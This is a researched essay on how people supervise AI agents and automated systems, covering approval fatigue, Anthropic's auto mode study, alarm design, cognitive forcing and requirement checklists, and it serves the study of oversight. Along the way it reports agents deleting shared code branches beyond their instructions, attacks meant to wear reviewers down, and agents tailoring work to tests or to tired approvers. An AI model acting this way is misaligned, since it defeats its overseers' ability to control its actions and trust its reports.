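Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop checking them closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may well underreport this. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

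Many people turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the request did not make clear what would happen, and some reports involved both. A request to run a script, for instance, may not show what the script deletes. Attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind researchers, who anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

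Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate alone can't show whether they review requests carefully. If 3% of requests were bad, a reviewer who rejected only those and a reviewer who rejected 3% at random would both approve 97%, but the second would let through about 97% of the bad requests.

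The rate also leaves out actions that never produce a request. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and about half of command-line users have written rules that automatically allow some commands. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%. The increase since then could mean that people have become less careful, that the agent makes fewer bad requests, or that different people now see the requests.

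Anthropic ran a coding study to test whether people catch dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, although people who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Still, almost seven out of eight people approved a command that would be clearly dangerous on a real project.

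An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught only 6. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap between auto mode and the testers is too large to dismiss for that reason. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans, replacing step-by-step approval.

The automated check also has trouble relating an action to the goal. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone too far, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

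### What people do with more experience

Experienced users approve fewer single steps and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

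Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and interrupting when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves each action can refuse it and seldom needs to interrupt. But Claude Code required approval by default when Anthropic collected these data, so some people may have taken time to change the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

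Interruptions are only weak evidence of good supervision. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody knows how many interruptions came in time, or how often people should have interrupted but didn't.

People seem more willing to object to plans than to single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. A plan is closer to the goal, so users can more easily see whether the two fit. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean the user prefers another approach.

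### When to approve steps and when to judge the whole

The best argument for approving individual steps is that some actions can't be undone. A later review can't unsend an email or restore the only copy of a deleted file. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. A careful person asked to approve the deletion could have stopped it.

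People do sometimes stop an agent from overstepping its task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. They blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and allowed 94% of those it required. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, although the task did not require it. The session was too short to cause much fatigue.

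Not every approval of an extra action was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may well have wanted.

Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could have banned any of these, but for 114 of 140 rules they chose to be asked each time. They then approved two thirds of the requests that went beyond the task. Setting rules in advance therefore gave them little protection, because they mostly put off the decision.

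One argument against approving every step is that most steps don't need approval. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface are irreversible. The estimate comes from an AI model that had limited information about what happened after each action, but if it is roughly right, someone who approves every action reviews about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one.

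Checking only at the end can waste time too. Suppose a task has 12 steps of one minute each, every step has a 5% chance of going wrong, and a check takes a minute and catches any error. After an error, the agent repeats everything since the last check. The expected total is then:

time = number of checks × (steps per check + 1) / 0.95^(steps per check)

| When the supervisor checks | Expected time |
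|---|---:|
| After every step | 25.3 minutes |
| After every 4 steps | 18.4 minutes |
| Only at the end | 24.1 minutes |

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed model of this kind to choose when an agent should stop for confirmation. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these intermediate checks than with a check only at the end, and 39 people preferred them. No group in the experiment checked every step, though one person in an earlier study said they would rather do the work themselves than check that often.

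Both calculations are meant to save time and assume that the agent can redo work it got wrong, so a supervisor can't use them to decide when to allow a payment. Approving each action suits payments, messages to customers and changes to a live database, especially when there are few of them and the request itself shows what could go wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use. For long tasks whose steps are easy to undo, such as writing code in a separate copy of a project or analyzing data, it makes more sense to approve the plan and then check the work against the goal at a few points.

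Many tasks need both. In the museum example, the agent could have restored anyone it dropped from the list, but once it sent the survey, the museum could not easily ask the same people again. The manager could have let the agent prepare the list without interruption, then checked the list closely before the agent sent the survey. By then the agent had left out 600 of the 1,000 people, and the manager could still have asked who they were.

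## Displays, alarms and other aids that redirect attention

A supervisor who checks an agent's work only at a few chosen points depends on an alarm for anything urgent in between. But attentional tunneling can make people miss the alarm, as the crew of Flight 401 missed the altitude chime. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, reasoned that people must stop attending to one thing before they can attend to another, and that an alarm only adds something else to look at, so they tried removing what the person was looking at.

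### A robot with a low battery

Twenty-three French defense staff each directed a real ground robot from a closed room, seeing its surroundings only through video on a screen. The robot drove itself to a search area and scanned for a target. The person then took over with a joystick and had to bring the camera within 1.5 meters of the target to read the words on both sides.

While the participant was busy with this, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event and the robot set off for its base. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with a "Low battery" message, the word "Supervised" flashed twice to show that the robot was driving itself, and the mission status changed to "Back to base". Participants had practiced for this event once and knew they should let the robot return immediately. But moving the joystick still overrode the robot, so they could carry on with the target.

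Eight of the 12 people without help carried on. The robot's behavior surprised them, but all eight said afterward that they had noticed none of the three changes.

The other 11 people had an aid. When the battery event began, the video disappeared for one second, and then an explanation of the robot's behavior took its place for three seconds. The video then returned with the explanation on top of it for another three seconds. The robot stood still while the aid was running. All 11 noticed the failure, and 10 let the robot return. The remaining person understood what had happened but thought the robot had enough power left to finish.

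| After the battery event | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who let the robot return | 4 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 91% | 60% |
| Areas looked at, of 9 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level (beats per minute) | 11.5 | 1.6 |

The groups were small, but a difference as large as the one in the first row would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The other rows are harder to interpret, because people who had let the robot go no longer had a target to read and had less reason to stare at the video.

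A bigger weakness is that the same aid hid the video, explained the problem and stopped the robot. No group saw the explanation without losing the video, so a large message across the picture might have worked just as well. One clue that hiding the video mattered is that nine of the 11 people looked somewhere else in the first second, before the explanation appeared, and eight of those looked at the battery or the mission status. But with the video gone, there was little else to look at.

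The experimenters also knew exactly when the battery would fail and could guess where everyone would be looking. A real system would have to work out both. Dehais and colleagues would use such an aid only in very dangerous situations, after ordinary alerts have failed. The aid can't ensure a good decision, though. In an earlier flight-simulator experiment that they cite, 2 of 13 pilots with a similar aid continued a landing they knew was dangerous.

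### Making the alarm harder to miss

Some ordinary alarms work much better than others. In *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014), 30 air traffic specialists, mostly engineers, guided an aircraft along a route while acknowledging alerts elsewhere on a large screen. The researchers tested five alert designs, showing each 240 times.

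People missed 20 of the alerts that used plain colored text and 21 of those that used blinking text. Controllers already used both designs at work, the blinking one for aircraft that were getting too close together. The other three designs used movement, and nobody missed any of those alerts. But two of these designs made people worse at guiding their own aircraft. In one, circles closed in on the aircraft that needed attention, and in the other, the rest of the screen darkened. The darkened screen resembles the vanishing video, and participants found it extremely intrusive. The third design, a set of yellow arrowheads pulsing around the aircraft's label, was the best compromise.

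Those participants saw an alert about every 30 seconds and had been told to prioritize them. In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) gave 22 experienced controllers six alerts in 15 minutes of demanding traffic. The controllers missed 42% of the alerts that used the same kind of blinking text.

When a faint orange-red flash covered the whole screen for 0.3 seconds with each alert, participants missed 31% of the alerts. Their average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds, with no detectable harm to their main task. Nobody had told them about the flash. Half worked out what it was for, and they detected 92% of the alerts. The other half thought it was a fault or a deliberate distraction, and detected only 47%.

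Training would probably help, but this comparison can't show how much. Understanding the flash may have helped controllers notice the alerts, but a controller who happened to spot an alert right after a flash was also better placed to work out what the flash meant.

### Hiding something the supervisor needs

The robot's operators lost little when the video disappeared, because the robot had stopped. *The Attention-Aware Pipeline* (2026) describes a case where hiding something would do more harm. Srinivasan and Elmqvist tracked the eyes of four musicians rehearsing as a band. The bassist spent 66% of the time looking at the lead guitarist, who led the band, and hardly looked at the singer. A headset that dimmed the guitarist might broaden the bassist's attention, but it would also remove the cues the bassist needed to stay in time.

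The bassist might also turn to something other than the singer. If that were the music stand, the headset might dim it next, and so on until there was little left to see. These are predictions about a system that Srinivasan and Elmqvist have not built. They plan to begin with a single musician reading sheet music.

Adding information can also cause trouble. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, eight pairs of people searched 3D scenes while a colored overlay showed where each partner had looked. The overlay helped them in a sparse scene but hindered them in a detailed one. This is a problem for designers because supervisors probably need the most help with crowded displays.

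### Telling tunneling from concentration

An automatic aid has to detect tunneling before it can interrupt the tunneling. Dehais and colleagues consider gaze the most promising signal because it shows both when and where attention has narrowed. Heart rate is less useful because it varies between people, responds to emotion and is hard to interpret over short periods.

But a long look does not prove that someone is tunneling, because tunneling also depends on what they are neglecting. The band's singer spent half the time watching the guitarist, perhaps for good reason. Srinivasan and Elmqvist suspected the bassist of tunneling partly because the bassist blinked more than twice as often as a person at rest. The drummer blinked even more, yet looked around the most. The researchers attributed the drummer's blinking to the physical work of drumming, which shows that blink rate can easily mislead.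 They say the threshold between healthy concentration and tunneling is still unknown.

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven partly automated cars from around 2017. The most common way to judge driver engagement was through steering, for example by sensing hands on the wheel. This is a proxy measure, and a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. Only Cadillac used a camera facing the driver.

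Tesla's system first displayed a message asking the driver to hold the wheel. Two seconds later the edge of the instrument display began to pulse, and after 15 seconds the car beeped. At about 30 seconds it began to slow down, and soon afterward it turned on its hazard lights. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds. Still, slowing down does not depend on the driver noticing anything, so it can help when the driver has missed every alarm.

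### Showing what changed

A supervisor who does respond to an alarm may not know what happened before it sounded. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested an aid for this problem in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*. In their study, 22 students supervised a simulated ship while a computer held it in position. The students monitored nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power. When an alarm sounded, they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship.

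In half the scenarios, the students spent the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task. In half, arrows marked the readings that had changed significantly.

| | Without arrows | With arrows |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct responses, no interruption (difference not significant) | 80% | 70% |
| Correct responses after an interruption | 58% | 78% |
| Time to a correct response after an interruption | 26.4 s | 23.9 s |
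| Mental effort after an interruption (scale of 0–150) | 79 | 67 |

After an interruption, accuracy returned to about the normal level with the arrows, but speed did not. Students who had watched throughout without the arrows needed only 14.6 seconds. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows showed what had changed but did not remind people what they had been doing. The arrows gave no benefit to students who had not been interrupted, and some complained that the arrows distracted them. It may therefore be best to show them only when a supervisor returns.

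The experiment suited the aid because the rules for choosing a response depended largely on counting unusual changes, which the arrows marked. Professional operators face messier problems and know their ships better than students do, so they might benefit less.

### Showing the system's goals and limits

Supervisors also need to know how a change affects the overall goal. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1992, is meant to show this. Designers first describe the system at several levels, from its purpose and the physical laws that govern it down to individual components. They then build a display that connects the levels, so an operator can see why a component matters and how the system achieves its purpose.

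At Three Mile Island, for instance, such a display could have plotted the coolant's temperature and pressure against its boiling point. The operators would then have seen that the coolant was turning to steam, without working it out from separate readings.

*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) cites several experiments in which ecological displays helped people diagnose faulty sensors. The best display for noticing a problem may differ from the best one for understanding it. In one experiment, people detected a fault soonest when the display kept related readings relatively separate, but diagnosed it fastest and most accurately when the display combined them.

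One experiment used a simplified air traffic control task. For any aircraft, a diagram showed which combinations of speed and direction would eventually bring it too close to another. The automation gave advice and carried it out after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. In some runs, one aircraft's reported position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong.

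All 16 participants, students and staff at a Dutch university, had the diagram. Half could also click a danger zone in it to highlight the aircraft responsible, or point at an aircraft to highlight its zone. This half was significantly better at finding the misreported aircraft and explaining the error when traffic was complex, but there was no significant difference when it was simple.

Better diagnosis did not clearly lead to better decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected wrong advice, and both accepted a lot of it. Ten of the 16 participants mainly wanted to control the aircraft themselves. The simulator allowed this only after an aircraft had received advice, so they often accepted the advice and then gave their own commands. Their acceptances are therefore weak evidence that they believed the advice.

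The experiment tested the links within an ecological display and did not compare such a display with a conventional one. Borst and colleagues also point out that a display showing every workable option makes people more likely to disagree with the one the automation has chosen. They note that this is useful when the automation is often wrong, but when it is nearly always right, the supervisor may spend time replacing good solutions with others that are no better.

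### Helping supervisors choose what comes first

Supervisors with too many alarms need help choosing among them. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not deal with 67% of the alerts and considered 83% to be false alarms.

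By those figures, about 760 alerts a day were real, and a team could handle about 1,480 in total. A team that chose at random would reach about 250 of the real ones, but a perfect ranking would let it reach them all.

Conklin and colleagues propose a system for a submarine technician who has to review an AI's security alerts, and the reasoning behind them, while doing other work. It would rank each alert by risk and estimate how busy the technician is from the submarine's own data, such as the number of nearby vessels, so the technician would not have to wear sensors. When the technician was busy, the AI would handle more of the minor alerts itself. When the submarine's communications were open to attack, the system would interrupt the technician more readily.

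The technician might come to approve whatever alerts the system selects for review. To guard against this, Conklin and colleagues propose keeping a record of the alerts the system handles alone and occasionally having the technician review some of them. They have not tested the system, and they present its central idea, that conditions aboard predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis.

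Earlier experiments give two reasons for caution. An aid can absorb the supervisor's attention, as the drone operators' planning display did. People may also know which problem matters more and still finish the less important one first, as some did in the fire experiment. In the switching-cost model, a ranking can make the new problem's priority clear without making the old one easier to leave.

### Dividing the work within a crew

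Another solution is to have one person deal with the problem while another watches everything else. The captain of Flight 401 had enough people to do this but did not assign anyone to watch the flight.

Pilots in the pooled simulator studies missed 32% of unexpected events. If two such pilots looked around independently, both would miss an event only about 10% of the time (0.32 × 0.32). The second pilot would hardly help if both were absorbed in the same problem, such as a light bulb. Assigning one pilot to watch the flight is a way to keep their attention separate.

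Pilots flew alone in many of those studies, so the results can't show how close real crews come to 10%. One accident like Flight 401 also can't show how often assigning someone to watch would help. On a long, quiet flight, a person who only watches tends to become less vigilant.

Cabrall and colleagues surveyed influential research on keeping supervisors engaged. About 70% or more of the studies recommended supporting people's thinking or making better use of information about the task and its surroundings. Fewer than about 5% recommended avoiding the role of human supervisor altogether. These figures don't measure how well each approach works, so avoiding the role may still be better when people can't reliably supervise a system for long periods.

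### What has been tested with AI agents

Researchers have tried versions of two of these ideas, alarms and ecological displays, with people supervising AI agents. Long and colleagues' dashboard is a kind of alarm, and they report that it helped users notice when an agent needed them. Hossain and colleagues' fuller approval screens resemble ecological displays because they relate a single action to the user's instructions and to earlier steps. People using these screens approved fewer unsafe requests.

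The case for the other aids rests on analogy, and some of the analogies are weak. Blanking part of the screen could help a developer who is so absorbed in one agent that they miss another's question. But many developers are not watching an agent at all, and blanking would not show those who trust a passing test what the test leaves out. Gaze tracking also looks less promising for code than for cockpits, judging by the gym experiment.

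The ship experiment is closer to what developers do, because a developer returning to an agent has to find out what changed. Coding tools already list changed files, but the students' slow responses suggest that developers would also benefit from a reminder of what they had asked for and already checked.

Stopping until the supervisor responds may carry over best, because a coding agent, unlike an airliner in flight, can usually pause before it deletes something. The main drawback is delay, which can add up if the supervisor doesn't notice that the agent has stopped.

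## Ways to keep supervision tied to the overall goal

When an agent pauses before deleting something, its supervisor has time to think but still needs a standard for judging the action. Researchers have proposed ways to keep the overall goal in view before the agent starts, while it works and when it hands over the result.

A made-up task can show what these methods involve. A company's billing system can charge subscribers but can't refund them, so staff send refunds by hand through the payment company's website. A developer asks a coding agent to add refunds to the system.

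### Stating the goal and reviewing the plan

The developer could just type "add refunds". With ten more minutes, they could also write this down:

- The goal is that customers get back the right amount, once, and that the company's accounts show it.
- The agent must work on a copy of the system, and can't move real money or alter past records.
- The work has failed if a customer gets back more than they paid, gets the same refund twice, or gets a refund that never reaches the accounts.

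The agent then proposes a plan with the step "Reject any refund larger than the original charge." A developer who read only the plan would probably approve this, but one who compared it with the list might think of a customer who paid $100 and asks for two refunds, of $60 and $50. Each is smaller than the charge, so the system would send both, for a total of $110. The rule needs to compare the charge with the total of its refunds.

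There is little evidence that this kind of preparation helps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in an agent's planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Users may need something to compare the plan with, which taking part in the planning does not give them.

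Even a careful list will be incomplete, so the developer should expect to revise it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, and the three users disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Few people would think to specify this before seeing the prices. In other tasks, some users changed what they wanted once they saw a result.

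### Changing the objective while the agent works

In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, an incomplete objective does much less harm if the supervisor keeps correcting it. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues let people correct the objective during a simulated military mission. Thirty students and researchers each supervised four unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. An automated planner divided the tasks among the vehicles.

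Ten people used a planner with a fixed objective. Another ten could give the planner one of five priorities at a time, such as covering ground, tracking targets or saving fuel. The remaining ten could choose any combination of the five.

The groups did not differ significantly in overall performance, but participants who could combine priorities seemed to have better situation awareness. They updated the labels of unidentified targets more accurately than the fixed-objective group and answered questions about the mission more accurately than the single-priority group. They also changed the objective less often, 12.4 times in 20 minutes compared with 28.3 for the single-priority group. They rated their own performance higher than the other groups rated theirs, although it was no better by the experiment's measures.

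When the orders were to look for new targets first, the single-priority group found the most. But three of its members destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues think the constant changes gave these operators more chances to make a mistake. With only three cases, the difference could also be chance. If the three operators had been distributed among the groups at random, all of them would have landed in the same group about 9% of the time.

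Such experiments are difficult to score. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier one by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions with instructions to maximize target value and minimize time. By those two measures, people made the best plans when they could not change the planner's objective. But they said afterward that they had also considered other things, such as risk. An evaluator who looked only at value and time would conclude that human control had made the plans worse, when people may have had a broader goal.

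In the refund task, the finance department might ask halfway through for the accounts to come first. The developer can change the order of the work but should keep the limits and the list of failures in place. Telling the agent only to "get the accounts working" would be like giving the planner a single priority.

### Making the supervisor think before approving

Most of the refund work needs no approval, because the developer can discard the copy if something goes wrong. A pause makes sense before the agent changes how the live system stores charges and before the new code gets access to real money. Checks at a few intermediate points also saved time in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

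A pause is useful only if the developer thinks during it, for example by working out the expected result before looking at the agent's. Suppose the agent does a trial run on last month's refunds without sending any money. The developer first calculates from the company's records that the refunds came to $1,840, then sees that the agent's total is $1,860. The extra $20 comes from a customer who paid $80 for a $100 subscription and would have been refunded the full $100. If the developer had seen $1,860 first, it would probably have looked fine.

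A step like this, which makes people reason before they accept an answer, is called cognitive forcing. De Jong (2026) discusses several experiments on it in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. One, from 2021, analyzed the choices of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

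| | Suggestion shown immediately | With a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the ingredient right when the AI was wrong, but people using it still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The table implies that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. If those rough figures held elsewhere, forcing would increase correct answers only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. With a more reliable agent, it makes sense mainly where a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary correction, as it may with payments.

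People also tended to do best when the AI was wrong in the conditions they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy hard thinking gained the most. Others got better at finding the ingredient, but not significantly better at the whole task of finding it and choosing the best substitute.

In a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues, people used cognitive forcing when they felt able to work out the answer themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. A developer who knows little about accounting might therefore guess the total or copy the agent's, so someone from finance should work it out instead.

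Making an agent's work easier to check can also help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) report five experiments with 731 people. They found that people's reliance on wrong answers depended on how hard the answers were to check and how much a right answer paid. They suggest that many explanations fail to help because the explanations don't make checking much easier. A list of last month's refunds beside the agent's figures might therefore help a supervisor more than another paragraph about how the code works.

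De Jong points out that most of this research covers a single session. People who meet the same prompt every day may learn to answer it without thinking, much as they dismiss repeated warnings. Employers who measure speed may also remove the prompts, or buy a competing tool that has none. Two forced pauses per project seem more likely to last than twenty a day.

### Listing what nobody has tested

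When the agent finishes, it might report that refunds work and all the tests pass. A more useful report would go through the requirements one by one.

| Requirement or assumption | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A customer can get a full refund | The agent, with its own test | Passed |
| Refunds on one charge never exceed the charge | The developer, with $60 and $50 | Passed |
| Discounted customers get back what they paid | Finance, with last month's refunds | Passed after a correction |
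| Nobody gets the same refund twice | Nobody | Not tested |
| Every refund reaches the accounts | Nobody | Not tested |
| The company also refunds sales tax | Nobody | The agent assumed this |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar format. Twelve people used three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written answer with claims linked to screenshots. The third listed the requirements, marked those the agent had met, and included the agent's assumptions.

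| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Answer with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People did best with the list of requirements and assumptions, but they took about a third longer with it than with the other two summaries. The ranking is uncertain because each summary came with different questions and the percentages for wrong answers are based on only 23 judgments each.

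Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. The flowchart seems to have encouraged this, because it showed the process but not whether the agent had done each step properly. But people also became confused when a summary left out the process. With the list, they went back to the agent's full record more often.

The researchers then combined the list with easier access to the agent's steps and tested the result on another 12 people. They compared it with the original interface using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. People found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). The test was too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. An employer who measured only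 speed and confidence would see clear improvements in both, although higher confidence is a warning sign when people have missed an error.

*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar gain in speed from an interface for reading long trajectories. With it, eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about what an agent had done, compared with 145 seconds on an ordinary dashboard. The questions tested whether people could find and understand information, not whether they could spot an agent's mistakes.

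For the refund task, the list may help most by showing what hasn't been checked. A developer who reads that nobody has tested for double refunds knows to test for them next, which is harder to learn from a flowchart of the steps the agent took.

### Using checks the agent did not write or see

Suppose the agent now writes a test for double refunds, using a stand-in for the payment company that always replies at once. The code sends one refund, gets one reply and passes. In real use, the payment company may send the money but its reply may get lost. The billing system would then treat the refund as failed and send it again.

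Another person could find this by writing a test in which the first reply never arrives. They should write it from the list of failures, without looking at the agent's code or tests, so that they are less likely to make the same assumptions as the agent. They should also keep the test where the agent can't read it, so that the agent can't tailor its code to it. The test will still miss any failure that isn't on the list, just as several measures can all miss the same problem.

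A second AI is cheaper than a second person, and it can be very good at catching some kinds of error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with short functions that each contained one planted bug. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, on every run. When the bugs broke rules specific to a business or field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the rule was. Sometimes the AI raised a plausible concern and missed the real fault. A panel of four models from three families showed the same range, so using different models did not solve the problem. Each experiment used only five functions, so the exact percentages mean little.

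In the refund task, an AI reviewer would very likely catch code that accepts a negative refund, but it can't enforce the rule that annual subscribers lose their right to a refund after 30 days unless someone has given it that rule. The company needs to give the reviewer its requirements, and the developer has to decide which rules to include.

AI reviewers also check things that people don't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess AI-written reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the papers' code, which they thought a human reviewer wouldn't have done. One wrote that if the code was correct, the paper's core data were wrong. Another said they hadn't read all the code and so couldn't be sure the AI was right. These comments show that an AI can find problems people would miss, but they don't measure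 how often it does so or how many false alarms it raises. Someone still has to confirm its findings, though checking a specific claim about one line is quicker than searching a whole program.

### Keeping supervisors able to supervise

All of these steps depend on a person who is alert and understands the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long-term use of agents undermines both alertness and understanding. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators get less practice as a machine does more, yet must still take over when something unusual goes wrong.

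Mitchell and colleagues add that poor supervision may also affect the agents. Tired supervisors approve work that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers train agents on those approvals as signs of success, the agents will learn to produce more of that work. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained models on the approvals of raters who had made a normal effort.

The paper collects proposals from earlier research and adds a few new ones, but does not test any of them. The table lists the main proposals and the closest evidence for each.

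| Proposal | Example in the refund task | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at important decisions | Work out the total before seeing the agent's | Short experiments with AI advice |
| Interfaces that restore awareness | Show all related changes together | Small studies, with faster review but little gain in accuracy |
| Planted errors | Add a known mistake and see whether the developer catches it | Anthropic's study with dangerous commands, which measured attention but did not try to improve it |
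| Training in what errors to expect | Show developers past billing mistakes | Dissanayake's participants did better after seeing their first results |
| Rotation between tasks and between work with and without AI | Write every fifth feature by hand | A 1996 experiment on monitoring automation |
| Regular practice without AI | Reconcile a month's refunds by hand | Untested with supervisors of AI agents |
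| Tracking whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | Record whether the developer opens the payment logs | Untested (a new proposal) |
| Tracking whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire | Compare morning and evening summaries | Untested (a new proposal) |

In the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who had been monitoring an automated task took it over for ten minutes, and afterward they detected more of the automation's failures. The experiment lasted only a few sessions, so it is stronger evidence for switching tasks to stay alert than for long-term practice to preserve skill.

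Some of the other proposals have obvious drawbacks. A company that records how long its staff spend on reviews can use the same data to judge their performance, and staff who know this may leave the page open longer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

They also answer three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that search engines give people results to evaluate, while agents ask them to authorize actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The distinction between evaluating results and authorizing actions is convincing, but some of their evidence for lasting harm is weak. People's own accounts of losing focus and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI don't measure how well anyone supervises an agent.

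Better tools and explanations may not be enough to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues say that better tools are necessary but can't fix overwork or a supervisor's lack of expertise. The results of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support this view, since a carefully designed interface made people faster and more confident without making them noticeably more accurate.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will not need human supervision. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI, that safety rules require supervision now, and that even a good agent has to serve people who want different things. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will produce well-aligned AI, because users prefer fluent and agreeable answers.

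Anthropic's test of auto mode is harder for them to answer, because the automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Training and rotation would have to improve people's performance enormously to close that gap, so it seems better to rely on the check to recognize dangerous commands. But when the check missed one, it was mostly because it had misjudged what the user had agreed to. People can contribute more by stating clearly what they want and allow, which is also where the refund task began.

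### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse what the system does.

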